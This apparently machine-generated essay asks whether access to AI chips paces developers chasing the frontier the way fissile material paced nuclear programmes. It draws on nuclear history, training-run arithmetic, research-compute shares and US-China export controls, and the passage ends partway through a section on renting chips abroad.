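# Does compute pace AI followers the way fissile material paced nuclear followers?

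## What did it mean for fissile material to pace a nuclear programme?

Every nuclear weapon depends on a chain reaction in fissile material, which here means plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The United States exploded the first such weapon in July 1945, and four states had followed by 1964. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) counts nine states with nuclear weapons now. The usual explanation for why each follower needed years to catch up is that the material was very hard to get, even though the physics was widely known.

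People who study artificial intelligence have borrowed this explanation. Training an advanced AI model takes a vast amount of calculation on specialised chips that few factories can make, so a developer without them may have to wait, however good its researchers are. On this view, a shortage of chips holds back developers chasing the leader in AI much as a shortage of fissile material held back states chasing the United States. The comparison could fail because computing power might behave differently from plutonium, or because fissile material might never have set the pace of nuclear programmes as firmly as people assume.

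### Pacing items

A project's pacing item is the input or step that determines when the whole project finishes, because everything else can be ready sooner. Suppose a project has two tasks that two teams can work on at the same time, and one takes a year while the other takes five. The project then takes five years. If the shorter task takes six months or three years instead, the finishing date doesn't change. But a six-month delay to the five-year task makes the whole project six months late, so that task is the pacing item.

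A pacing item is defined by how long it takes, so it need not be the most expensive or most intellectually demanding part of a project, though these are easy to confuse. It also depends on how long the other tasks take. If somebody finds a way to do the five-year task in six months, the one-year task becomes the pacing item without becoming any harder.

A physical input keeps pacing a project only under fairly strict conditions, because clever and well-funded people will try to get round this kind of delay. The input has to be indispensable, it has to take longer to obtain than anything else the project needs, and nothing can substitute for it. The first and last conditions are nearly the same, but an input can be indispensable and still partly replaceable. An office cannot run without electricity, for example, but better insulation reduces how much it needs. The pace depends on whether money,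 skill or cunning can reduce the quantity that the project has to wait for.

### Plants and laboratories

Fissile material was indispensable because it sustains the weapon's chain reaction, and it had no real substitute. A state could use either plutonium or enriched uranium, and most states that wanted a bomb pursued both at some point, but better physicists could not make up for having neither.

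Most of the money spent on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, went to the sites that produced fissile material. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists spending by site to the end of 1945, a total of $1.89 billion in the money of the time. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, home of the uranium enrichment plants, took $1.19 billion, and Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium, took $390 million. Together they account for about 84 percent of the total. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, took $74 million, or 4 percent. Adding the separate line for research and development raises that share to just under 8 percent. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) concludes in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of scientific research. He notes that nearly three quarters of the money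 went on constructing and equipping the system, and the rest on running it.

Spending alone doesn't show what paced the project. Los Alamos took 4 percent of the budget, but design could still have been the slowest step. Wellerstein has better evidence from wartime Germany. German scientists had some things wrong and lagged on others, but their general understanding was not too far behind. Germany still came nowhere near a bomb, because it never began turning laboratory knowledge into an industrial programme. The United States trusted its uranium bomb enough to drop it on Hiroshima without testing it first, which suggests that the designers of that bomb were waiting for the plants to produce enough uranium.

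### From kilograms to a date

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, defines a "significant quantity" in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive ...". The current values are 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that these are planning figures, which inspectors use to decide how often to visit a site so that nobody can divert that much between visits. They are not the minimum for a bomb, although journalists and even specialists often treat them that way. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect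 about twice as often, and it is already short of money.

With a quantity in hand, the date of a first weapon is a matter of division. Call the quantity Q and the yearly output of the plant r. Then, counting from the decision to start:

time to first weapon = the longer of (design time) and (time to build the plant + Q ÷ r), plus finishing time

In an invented example, a state starts designing a weapon and building a plutonium plant at the same time. The design takes three years and the plant takes four. The plant yields 16 kilograms a year, so the first 8 kilograms are ready at four and a half years, eighteen months after the design is finished. Finishing the design in a week would save no time. Doubling the plant's output would save three months, and so would using the American threshold of 4 kilograms instead of 8. The dispute over the right threshold is important for inspectors, but it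 has little effect on the date. Opening the plant a year early would save a full year. Output makes a large difference only if the plant is small. At 4 kilograms a year, the first 8 kilograms take two years to produce, and the total rises to six years. For a plant of any reasonable size, most of the wait comes before production starts.

The finishing time, in which a state turns material into weapon components, is short by comparison. The IAEA estimates that it ranges from about a week to a year, depending on the material's initial form. These estimates assume that the state has already built and tested all the other parts of the weapon and has the necessary workshops ready. The IAEA's inspection rules therefore treat fissile material as the pacing item. This is a cautious assumption for an inspector, but citing it as proof that the other parts really are ready first would be circular.

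The inspectors' habits may also be a poor guide to which stage takes longest. Allison and Herzog point out that the last stages of weapon-making can take place in small, scattered laboratories, while enrichment and plutonium production need large installations or give off detectable traces. Monitoring has therefore long concentrated on fissile material as both a constraint and a warning sign. Inspectors would have good reason to watch the large plants even if the work in small laboratories took longer.

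### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons, tested the claim about design more directly. American analysts had begun to worry about the "Nth country", the unspecified next state to get the bomb, and the laboratory wanted to find out how far such a state could get without access to secrets. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington that collects declassified documents, has published the records of the exercise that the government has released.

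In the spring of 1964 Livermore assigned two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon with a militarily significant yield, one that even in small numbers would change how other governments treated a small country. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could read anything in the open literature and ask for unclassified computing and technical help, but they had to avoid classified information. They could communicate with the committee supervising them only in writing, so that no one's facial expression would reveal that they were close to a correct answer.

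Livermore expected the work to take a year. It took closer to three, though the laboratory counted only "three man years" of effort. Dobson and Selden completed a first design by the end of 1965 and the final one in 1966, which underwent a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. By Dobson's account, James Frank, a veteran weapons designer at the laboratory, then told them that the device would have exploded with a force on the order of the Hiroshima bomb. They might have finished sooner if they had not chosen the more demanding of two known approaches, partly because it was the more appealing problem. Two reviewers of the experiment noted that a real government might care more about quick results.

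The same report estimated the cost of the rest of the imaginary programme. Plutonium production was "the major expense", at about $60 million for the plants and then roughly $10 million a year for fuel and the wages of several hundred people. So the Nth country needed two or three physicists for the design and a small industry to produce the plutonium.

This is good evidence that design knowledge was not the slowest step, but it has limits. When asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested not, since these three were in the top quartile of American doctorates in the field. They also benefited from the leader's work. They knew that a bomb was possible, which the scientists at Los Alamos had not known, and they could draw on two decades of published research on explosives, reactors and nuclear physics. Frank doubted that there was any secret of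 the bomb that one country could pass to another on a few sheets of paper. He thought blueprints would convey some basic facts, but the understanding behind them would be much harder to transfer. The experiment was done entirely on paper, so nobody had to run a plant, where that understanding may matter most.

### The first four followers

The political scientist Jacques Hymans measures each state's project from the decision to pursue a bomb to the first successful test in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012). His figures for the four states that followed the United States are below.

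| State | Decision to pursue the bomb | First test | Years from decision to test | Years after the first US test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 4 |
| Britain | 1946 | 1952 | 6 | 7 |
| France | 1954 | 1960 | 6 | 15 |
| China | 1955 | 1964 | 9 | 19 |

The last two columns measure different things, because a follower's lag behind the leader includes any time before it started trying to catch up. France tested fifteen years after the United States, but it had no dedicated weapons project for nine of those years and caught up in the other six.

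The United States, starting from 1942 on the same reckoning, took three years. None of the four followers was as fast, although all of them knew that a bomb could be built and the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project. If ideas had been the main obstacle, we would expect the followers to have been faster than the leader. Their slowness fits the view that each had to build its own plants and that what they knew did little to speed up construction. It also fits the view that none of them could spend as freely as wartime America, and four cases are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

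### If the material got easier, why did followers get slower?

If the supply of fissile material determines when a country can build a nuclear weapon, an easier way of making that material should let countries build one sooner. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT, says the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, has offered an easier way for decades. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that nearly all states could build the basic 1960s version without foreign help or any material that export controls could stop. He bases this on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British government studies. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, he said the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Some countries, including Italy and Sweden, developed centrifuges but never built a weapon,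 which he attributes to their politics and alliances.

In the formula above, Kemp claims that the material branch has shrunk. If it falls from four and a half years to two and a half, the three-year design becomes the pacing item. Fissile material would still be indispensable and have no substitute, but it would no longer be the slowest part. The economist Thomas Schelling expected a similar change in 1976, predicting that within ten or fifteen years even comparatively non-industrial countries would have no great difficulty producing a bomb with government support. Two American nuclear veterans, Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, wrote in 2009 that any well-industrialised and determined society could build one in under three years, and sooner if it already had reactors or enrichment machinery.

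Nuclear weapons projects begun since 1970 have succeeded less often and taken longer than earlier ones. Hymans counts seventeen dedicated weapons projects. The seven that began before 1970 all succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded when he wrote, taking about seventeen years on average, and Iran's case was still open. This change is hard to explain by technology alone, because the technology was improving throughout.

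Hymans attributes the difference to management. Projects move quickly, he argues, when political leaders leave scientists and engineers in control of their own work, and slowly when leaders interfere, play favourites and demand the impossible. Most of the early followers had institutions that restrained such interference, but many of the later ones did not. His best cases are China and Iraq, which look at first like exceptions and which he compares in a later article, *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013). China in the 1950s was poor, isolated and in political turmoil, yet it tested a bomb three years ahead of its own schedule. Hymans credits the general in charge, Nie Rongzhen, who put expertise above political loyalty and shielded his experts from Mao. Iraq in the 1980s spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced no highly enriched uranium.

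The averages are probably limited evidence, because the three later successes varied so widely, taking eighteen years in Pakistan, five in South Africa and twenty-nine in North Korea. Later projects also had to work around the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 and the controls that developed alongside it. Hymans reasonably replies that inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s, and the slowdown was visible well before then. His detailed comparison of two cases is narrower than the averages, but seems to me more persuasive about causes.

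 Put plainly, the comparison of China with Iraq is better evidence about causes than the averages are.

Two episodes are more direct evidence, because in both the state already had fissile material. India was the only one of the seventeen with ready access to separated fissile material when it launched its project, in 1964, and it still took ten years to reach a test. How much a government wants a bomb also affects the timing, so India's delay may not have been entirely technical. Iraq is a clearer case. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it launched a crash programme to make a single bomb within months from a small stock of highly enriched uranium that France and Russia had supplied. The programme ran into technical problems and, by Hymans's account, made almost no progress.

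Iraq lacked something close to what sociologists call tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by doing a thing and cannot fully write down. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, argues that information and expertise are not enough to make a weapons programme succeed, and that intangible factors decide the outcome. BASIC's *The Reports of the Nexus Are Greatly Exaggerated* quotes her to challenge the common assumption that material and equipment are the largest obstacle. However, her evidence in the 2012 article comes from the American and Soviet bioweapons programmes, and it applies only partly to nuclear ones. Microbes multiply by themselves, and when the starting material is that easy to increase, skill is bound to look like the scarce input.

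Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, argues more mildly that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a nuclear programme but will lead to more early failures and higher costs. For example, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, whose network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea, stole centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European enrichment company. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (2025), argues that the theft may have slowed Pakistan down, because the plans were incomplete, described a design that Urenco had abandoned, and didn't include the designers' reasons for their choices. Montgomery cites an estimate by Kemp that Pakistan's centrifuge took six years to develop, compared with an average of two for simpler home-grown designs.

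Much of this dissent is compatible with the claim that fissile material paced nuclear programmes. Iraq's main programme failed because it lacked enriched uranium, and it lacked enriched uranium because its leaders ran the work badly. Everybody was waiting for the material, and organisation and skill determined how long they waited. Kemp's view is similar. He told MIT News that the hard part that remains is knowing how to run a research and development programme. The Iraqi crash programme is harder to reconcile with the claim, because it had the material and still lacked the know-how. Even in the nuclear case, then, the pace depended partly on knowledge, though much of it was knowledge of how to build and run things, which the Nth Country Experiment never tested.

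### The terms on the AI side

Compute can mean either the processing capacity of AI chips or the amount of calculation they perform, as if one word meant both a plutonium plant and the plutonium it makes. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), whose appendix compares compute with uranium, lists compute, data and algorithms as the three technical inputs to AI. Algorithms are the methods by which a model learns from the data, and all three inputs need skilled people.

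Researchers measure compute in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training creates a model by using chips to process huge amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers. Inference is running the trained model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. Both use compute, so a developer with a fixed stock of chips has to divide it between them.

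The division that gave a date for the first weapon also gives the length of a training run. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each performing a thousand trillion useful operations a second. In 100 days they perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With half the chips, the same training run takes 200 days.

The leader is the first developer to reach a given capability, and a follower is one that reaches it later. These developers were states in the nuclear cases and are usually companies in AI. A company can lead on one capability and follow on another.

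## How does using compute differ from using fissile material?

In an appendix, "The Compute-Uranium Analogy", Sastry and colleagues compare enriching uranium with making AI chips and training models on them. Miners dig uranium ore and process it into yellowcake, a concentrate. An enrichment plant turns the yellowcake into reactor fuel or, with further enrichment, into material for bombs. Chip factories turn raw materials into AI chips, which developers use to train a model that may or may not reach a worrying level of capability. Both processes are slow, expensive and difficult, and outsiders could in principle monitor them.

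They mainly ask whether governments could track chips the way inspectors track uranium. But they also discuss breakout time, the minimum time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon, which they say depends mainly on enrichment capacity. A state with more centrifuges finishes sooner, and presumably a developer with more chips does too.

In a footnote to the appendix, Sastry and colleagues complicate this by pointing out that a chip does the processing and data is the material it processes. So a chip is more like a centrifuge than a lump of uranium, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant. This seems right. A state without plutonium lacks an ingredient of the bomb, whereas a developer with too few chips lacks machinery, and may get by with less of it if it is willing to run it for longer.

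### Restricting access

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, accept much of the comparison. They write that bombs and large AI models both need finite physical inputs, and that large models can't be built without advanced chips. Few countries can make these chips, so governments can restrict who builds the most advanced systems. But they deny that anyone can contain a system once it is built. It is fairly easy to notice a country shipping reactors, centrifuges and scientists across a border, whereas a developer that publishes a model can do very little to control where it goes next. They add that AI is mostly developed by private firms, which built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023, while governments built two.

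AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) goes further and denies that AI has any excludable input, meaning one that somebody can keep others from getting. Compute comes closest, because the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the production of advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of restricted chips into China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms can partly make up for having fewer chips. Nuclear technology, by contrast, depends on finite raw materials that come from few places.

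That contrast probably makes fissile material look more excludable than it is. If Kemp is right about how easily states could build centrifuges, politics and management have done much to keep enriched uranium scarce. Sastry and colleagues' comparison of suppliers also suggests that chips are easier to control. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, tries to control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making advanced chips have only one. But chips aren't radioactive, so customs officers can't detect them at a port as they might detect uranium.

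These writers disagree less about pace than their titles suggest. AI Frontiers concedes that export controls give the country imposing them time before competitors catch up. Sastry and colleagues suggest, in their list of open questions, that compute controls may affect when others get a capability but not whether they get it. A pacing item only has to cause delay, so the missing chips could still determine when a follower finishes, even if it were certain to smuggle, make or do without them eventually.

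A different objection from AI Frontiers weakens the analogy more. The strategic value of a first nuclear weapon is binary, because a state either has one or doesn't, but the value of AI rises by degrees. A state with half the plutonium its design needs has no bomb, whereas a developer with half the compute can train a weaker model now or take twice as long to train the one it wanted. Physics more or less fixes how much plutonium a nuclear programme needs, but there is no comparable threshold for AI compute. The claim that compute paces followers is therefore too vague to test until someone specifies which capability they are trying to reach.

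### What gets used up

Fissile material stays inside the weapon, so each additional weapon needs its own supply. The IAEA's planning figure is about 8 kilograms of plutonium per bomb, so a plant that makes 16 kilograms a year needs five years to supply ten bombs. A state can recover the material when it retires a weapon, but a test explosion uses it up permanently.

A chip is free again as soon as a training run ends. It can then train another model, run experiments or process customers' queries. Another company can also use it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the industry, notes that SpaceX rents out some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google.

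A developer uses up chip time. If a chip sits idle for a week, that week's computation is lost, whereas plutonium stored for a week can still be used. A state can therefore prepare for a bomb by running a small reactor for years and accumulating plutonium, but an AI follower can't prepare for a training run by storing chips. It can only start early and train slowly, since a partly trained model preserves the results of the computation so far.

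Chips also wear out or become outdated. Public evidence on how long they last is thin, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) infers from OpenAI's reported long-term rental contracts that OpenAI's chips stay in use for several years. Many chips may be retired before they break because newer ones do more with the same electricity. By Epoch's figures, each chip in Nvidia's GB200 systems draws about 44 percent more power than the older H100, counting the equipment around it, but performs about two and a half times as many 8-bit operations (calculations on numbers stored in eight binary digits) per second. A developer with a fixed supply of power would get about 75 percent more calculation by switching. The old H100s would still work as well as before, and a follower with spare electricity could make good use of them.

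Chips and centrifuges can both be reused, so the bigger difference is in what they produce. A trained model is a file, which a developer can copy a thousand times for almost nothing and without more training. If enriched uranium could be copied this way, a state that had made enough for one bomb could fill an arsenal and shut its enrichment plant. Sastry and colleagues consider this a significant limit of their own analogy. They argue that nuclear design information has often not been enough to get a bomb, but a person with moderate expertise who obtains a trained model doesn't need the compute used to train it.

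The copies still need chips to run. As a rule of thumb, producing one token (a word or part of a word) takes about two operations (FLOP) for each of the model's active parameters, the internal numbers it uses at that step. A model with 100 billion active parameters would need about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. The 10²⁶ FLOP that might have gone into training it would produce 500 trillion tokens, or a million tokens a day for a year for about 1.4 million people. A small team can run a copy fairly cheaply, but a company serving hundreds of millions of heavy users needs an enormous number of chips.

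A nuclear state pays for fissile material once per weapon and then mostly has to look after it, while an AI developer pays for compute to make a model and again every time somebody uses it. Epoch AI estimates, mostly from press reports, that in 2024 OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on compute for running its models and about $5 billion on compute for research and development. The $1.8 billion probably leaves out what Microsoft spent on running the same models in its own products.

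### A training run in three weeks

If chips are machinery, we can ask how long they take to make one model. Suppose a follower has 35,000 B300-equivalents, each providing as much compute as one Nvidia B300 chip, and wants to do a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest could have taken more.

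Manufacturers quote the speed of chips like the B300 in several ways. NVIDIA's datasheet for the DGX B300, a machine with eight of these chips, lists 72 petaFLOPS of training performance, or 9 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for each chip. Figures like this often assume sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips zeros, but ordinary training can't rely on it. NVIDIA's product page for the same machine distinguishes "sparse" from "dense" figures, and a dense figure is normally half the sparse one. Halving the datasheet figure gives 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for each chip, in line with the dense 8-bit speed in SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300*.

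No developer gets the full speed out of its chips, because they spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. If 35 percent of the theoretical speed goes into useful training calculation, the sum is:

35,000 × 4.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 ≈ 5.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

10²⁶ ÷ (5.5 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 1.8 million seconds, or 21 days

These assumptions are somewhat generous. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume a utilisation of 15 to 35 percent for pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. They assume 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and learns from its successes, because the chips spend much of that stage generating attempts. Their figures are for an older chip with slower connections, so a B300 may achieve higher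 utilisation. They also treat 16-bit arithmetic, which runs at about half the speed of 8-bit, as the normal case. Only one model in their sample, MiniMax-M2, used 8-bit arithmetic for training.

| Arithmetic | Utilisation | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 35% | 21 days |
| 8-bit | 15% | 49 days |
| 8-bit | 35% for half the calculation, 10% for the other half | 47 days |
| 16-bit | 35% | 42 days |
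| 16-bit | 15% | 98 days |

All five rows assume that the chips are in one well-connected system and that nothing goes seriously wrong. The example of GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, suggests allowing months for training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for between 90 and 165 days. At 8-bit speeds, those chips are equivalent to 18,000 to 44,000 B300s, a range that includes the follower's 35,000. Part of the difference in training time is probably that GPT-4.5 was a bigger job. Epoch's ranges imply between 1 and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 35 percent utilisation.

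Even a three-month run is much shorter than the four years it took to build the nuclear plant in the earlier example, and it needs only a small share of the world's chips. The 35,000 B300s are equivalent to about 80,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, so the follower would need about 0.5% of that total, and less than 5% of what Epoch estimates OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025.

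The conclusion depends on the size of the fleet. With 3,500 B300-equivalents, the same run takes thirty weeks on the most favourable assumptions, which may well be longer than anything else the follower has to do. With 350, it takes nearly six years, by which time both the chips and the model would be badly out of date. Somewhere between 35,000 chips and a few hundred, the final run goes from being a modest delay to being the step that sets the follower's schedule.

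The order of the steps is different as well. A state can pile up plutonium while its physicists are still designing the weapon, since the reactor doesn't need the blueprint. A developer can't start the final run until it has settled how to train the model. So, counting from the decision to start:

time to the model = the longer of (time to work out the method) and (time to get the chips), plus the length of the final run

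A follower that already has 35,000 chips needs no time to get them. The final run then adds three weeks, or perhaps three months, to the time the follower needs to work out the method. By this formula, compute would pace such a follower only if the follower could work out the method in less time than the final run takes.

### Compute for experiments

The formula wrongly treats the method and the chips as separate. AI researchers learn how to train a model largely by training other models. They test ideas at small scale and then at larger scales, use models to generate data for later training, and train some models they never release. All of this uses the same kinds of chips as the final training run.

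Denain and Wu estimated what share of developers' research compute goes to the final runs. They had an earlier estimate for OpenAI, and early in 2026 two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their spending on research compute when they sold shares in Hong Kong. For each company, Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP in the final runs of its released models, converted that into dollars using plausible rental prices and utilisation rates, and divided by the company's total spending on research compute. They matched each period's spending with models released about a quarter later, because the work comes before the release.

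The last column below applies their shares to the three-week example to show how long 35,000 B300-equivalents would need for the final run and a proportionate amount of other research.

| Company | Period of spending | Spending on research compute | Share for final runs | Whole programme, if the final run takes 21 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 219 days |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 171 days |
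| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 93 days |

So three weeks becomes three to seven months. Denain and Wu warn that their figures are shares of spending, not of FLOP, since chips sit idle more during experiments, while researchers fix bugs or wait for the next job. This matters little for a timetable, because a rented chip costs the same per hour whether it is busy or idle, so the share of spending is roughly the share of chip time. A bigger problem is that a company's research covers several models at once, as well as ideas that fail, so the last column is only a rough guide to the preparation that one model needs.

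The individual figures are also uncertain. OpenAI's total comes from documents that journalists saw in 2024, which used projections for the last quarter, and Epoch had to guess how the company spread its research costs over several years. About 40 percent of MiniMax's estimated spending on final runs went on a single video model, Hailuo 02, which plausibly cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent, though this is a lower bound because the total still includes research on them. Errors of this size could double or halve a share, but they are unlikely to make final runs the main use of research compute at any of the three companies.

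The Manhattan Project spent most of its money on producing fissile material and little on research. OpenAI did nearly the reverse with its research compute in 2024, using around a tenth to produce the finished models and the rest to find out how to make them and for related work. The comparison is loose, because the Manhattan Project's spending includes buildings and wages, while OpenAI's figure covers only compute. Still, the Nth Country physicists could design a bomb without any plutonium, whereas an AI developer without chips would struggle even to do the research. A shortage of compute can therefore delay a follower by slowing its research, even if it has enough chips for the final training run.

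How much it slows research depends on how far good researchers can make up for missing chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that neither is much use without the other, since researchers need chips to test their ideas and somebody has to supply ideas that are worth testing. Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the rate of progress in software is proportional to

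(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

A follower with as much research labour as the leader and a tenth of the compute would then progress at 10^−0.45, or about 35 percent, of the leader's rate. To match that rate, it would need between six and seven times the leader's labour. The exponents are a modelling choice, so the exact numbers are not reliable, but the formula shows how a compute gap could slow a follower without making it wait for any particular training run.

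A follower might escape some of this by not repeating the leader's experiments. If it can learn which ideas work from publications, rumours or the leader's products, it can skip much of the searching and put more of its compute into final runs. Denain and Wu point out that followers should then put a larger share of their compute into final runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax does, at least when its video models are included, but Z.ai's share is barely higher, and three companies are too few to settle the question. MiniMax and Z.ai both still spend large amounts on experiments, which Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) takes as a sign that borrowed knowledge hasn't removed the need for them. It adds that a follower that understood the leader's method on the day of release would still need a new training run of, say, three months, during which the leader would move further ahead.

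The shares of spending may be the wrong measure, though. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less on all their research compute in a year than the roughly $500 million OpenAI had spent on final runs alone. Whatever share of their budgets went to experiments, they can't have repeated more than a small part of OpenAI's experiments. Either they learned a great deal from other people's results or they settled for much weaker models, and we can't tell which from a breakdown of their spending.

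## Can a follower buy, rent or smuggle the compute it lacks?

Most developers chasing the leader can get more chips if they have the money. American and European companies can order them from Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, or rent them from a cloud provider, but Chinese companies often can't do either. The US Commerce Department began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and has widened the restrictions, unevenly, ever since. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the newest rules, describes the long-run aim as limiting the compute that Chinese companies can use to develop and deploy frontier models. If a law can make compute the main limit on a follower's pace, we should see that effect among Chinese developers.

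### Who has how much

In *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, a report for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Pilz and Khan (2026) project that the top five American developers will have ten times as much compute as the top five Chinese developers at the end of 2026, with an 80 percent interval of 6 to 18 times. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) gives a similar ratio of 9 to 1 for the two countries, and considers it a more important advantage than America's research lead of a few months.

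Other estimates of the ratio of American to Chinese compute run from 6 to nearly 50, largely because they count different things. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note from the research firm Rhodium Group, compares the chips installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, wherever it is. Its ratios for the near future are 6 or 7. Suppose there are 100 units of compute in the United States and 10 in China, and Chinese companies rent another 6 in Southeast Asia. The ratio is 10 to 1 by location, but about 6 to 1 by Rhodium's method. Counting by user on both sides would also add the compute that American companies have abroad, which would push the ratio back up.

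An earlier IFP estimate is much higher, between 21 to 1 and 49 to 1. It covers only compute produced in 2026, not what each country already has, and assumes that China gets no AI chips through imports or smuggling. The range is wide because Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips are faster at 4-bit arithmetic than at 8-bit, and the estimate depends on which speed is used.

The choice of measure also matters for older chips. When a model generates text, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, and this often takes longer than the calculations. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads from memory, can therefore be a better guide to its value for inference than arithmetic speed, which matters more for training. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, does about 15 percent as much arithmetic a second as an H100 but reads memory about 20 percent faster. A company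 with 100,000 H20s therefore has the equivalent of about 15,000 H100s in arithmetic speed and 120,000 in memory bandwidth. So the American lead is probably smaller for running models than for training them, at least where Chinese companies own many chips of this kind.

A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can still have enough for a large training run. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 works out to more than 700,000 B300-equivalents. A developer with a tenth of that would have 70,000, twice as many as it would need to finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three weeks. Its disadvantage would be in running experiments before the training run and serving customers after it.

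Export controls don't explain the whole gap either. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a total of $650 billion in 2026, or about $160 billion each on average, so the spending ratio is also roughly 9 to 1. The match is partly coincidence, since Alibaba might have planned to spend more if it could have bought better chips. Still, the spending gap suggests that a Chinese developer free to buy any chips would have less compute than its American rivals for some years.

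### Buying chips

The first American limits applied to the performance of each chip, so Nvidia designed weaker chips, including the H20, that stayed within them. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 to China. *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions*, published that week by the Washington think tank CSIS, said such moves might buy time but were not a strategy. The administration allowed H20 sales again that summer. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a far stronger chip of the same generation as the H100, if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

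Chinese buyers needed Beijing's permission as well as Washington's, because Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. In August 2026, *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the two companies had received 10,000 each and that others could follow. The American licences were still in place at the beginning of December 2026, when Rhodium described withdrawing them as one part of a stricter policy.

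An H200 does arithmetic at about the same speed as an H100, so each company's 10,000 chips are equivalent to about 4,400 B300s. On the most favourable assumptions from the earlier example, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take each company five and a half months on these chips. That is slow but not hopeless, and both companies had other chips.

A buyer can make up for a limit on the power of each chip by using more chips. IFP made this point when it argued against selling China the B30A, a reduced version of the B300. It estimated that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20 percent more than a cluster of B300s with the same total arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. On that estimate, a rule that allowed the B30A and banned the B300 would work much like a 20 percent tax. It would delay a follower only if the follower was already short of money or if Nvidia couldn't make enough chips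 for everyone. In the second case, IFP noted, selling chips to China would leave fewer for customers elsewhere.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips could often rent them legally. American rules required a licence to export the chips to a company headquartered in China, including its subsidiaries in other countries. But a non-Chinese company could buy them for a data centre in Southeast Asia and let Chinese customers use them over the internet. A customer can train a model from another country by sending data and instructions to the data centre, then downloading the trained model.

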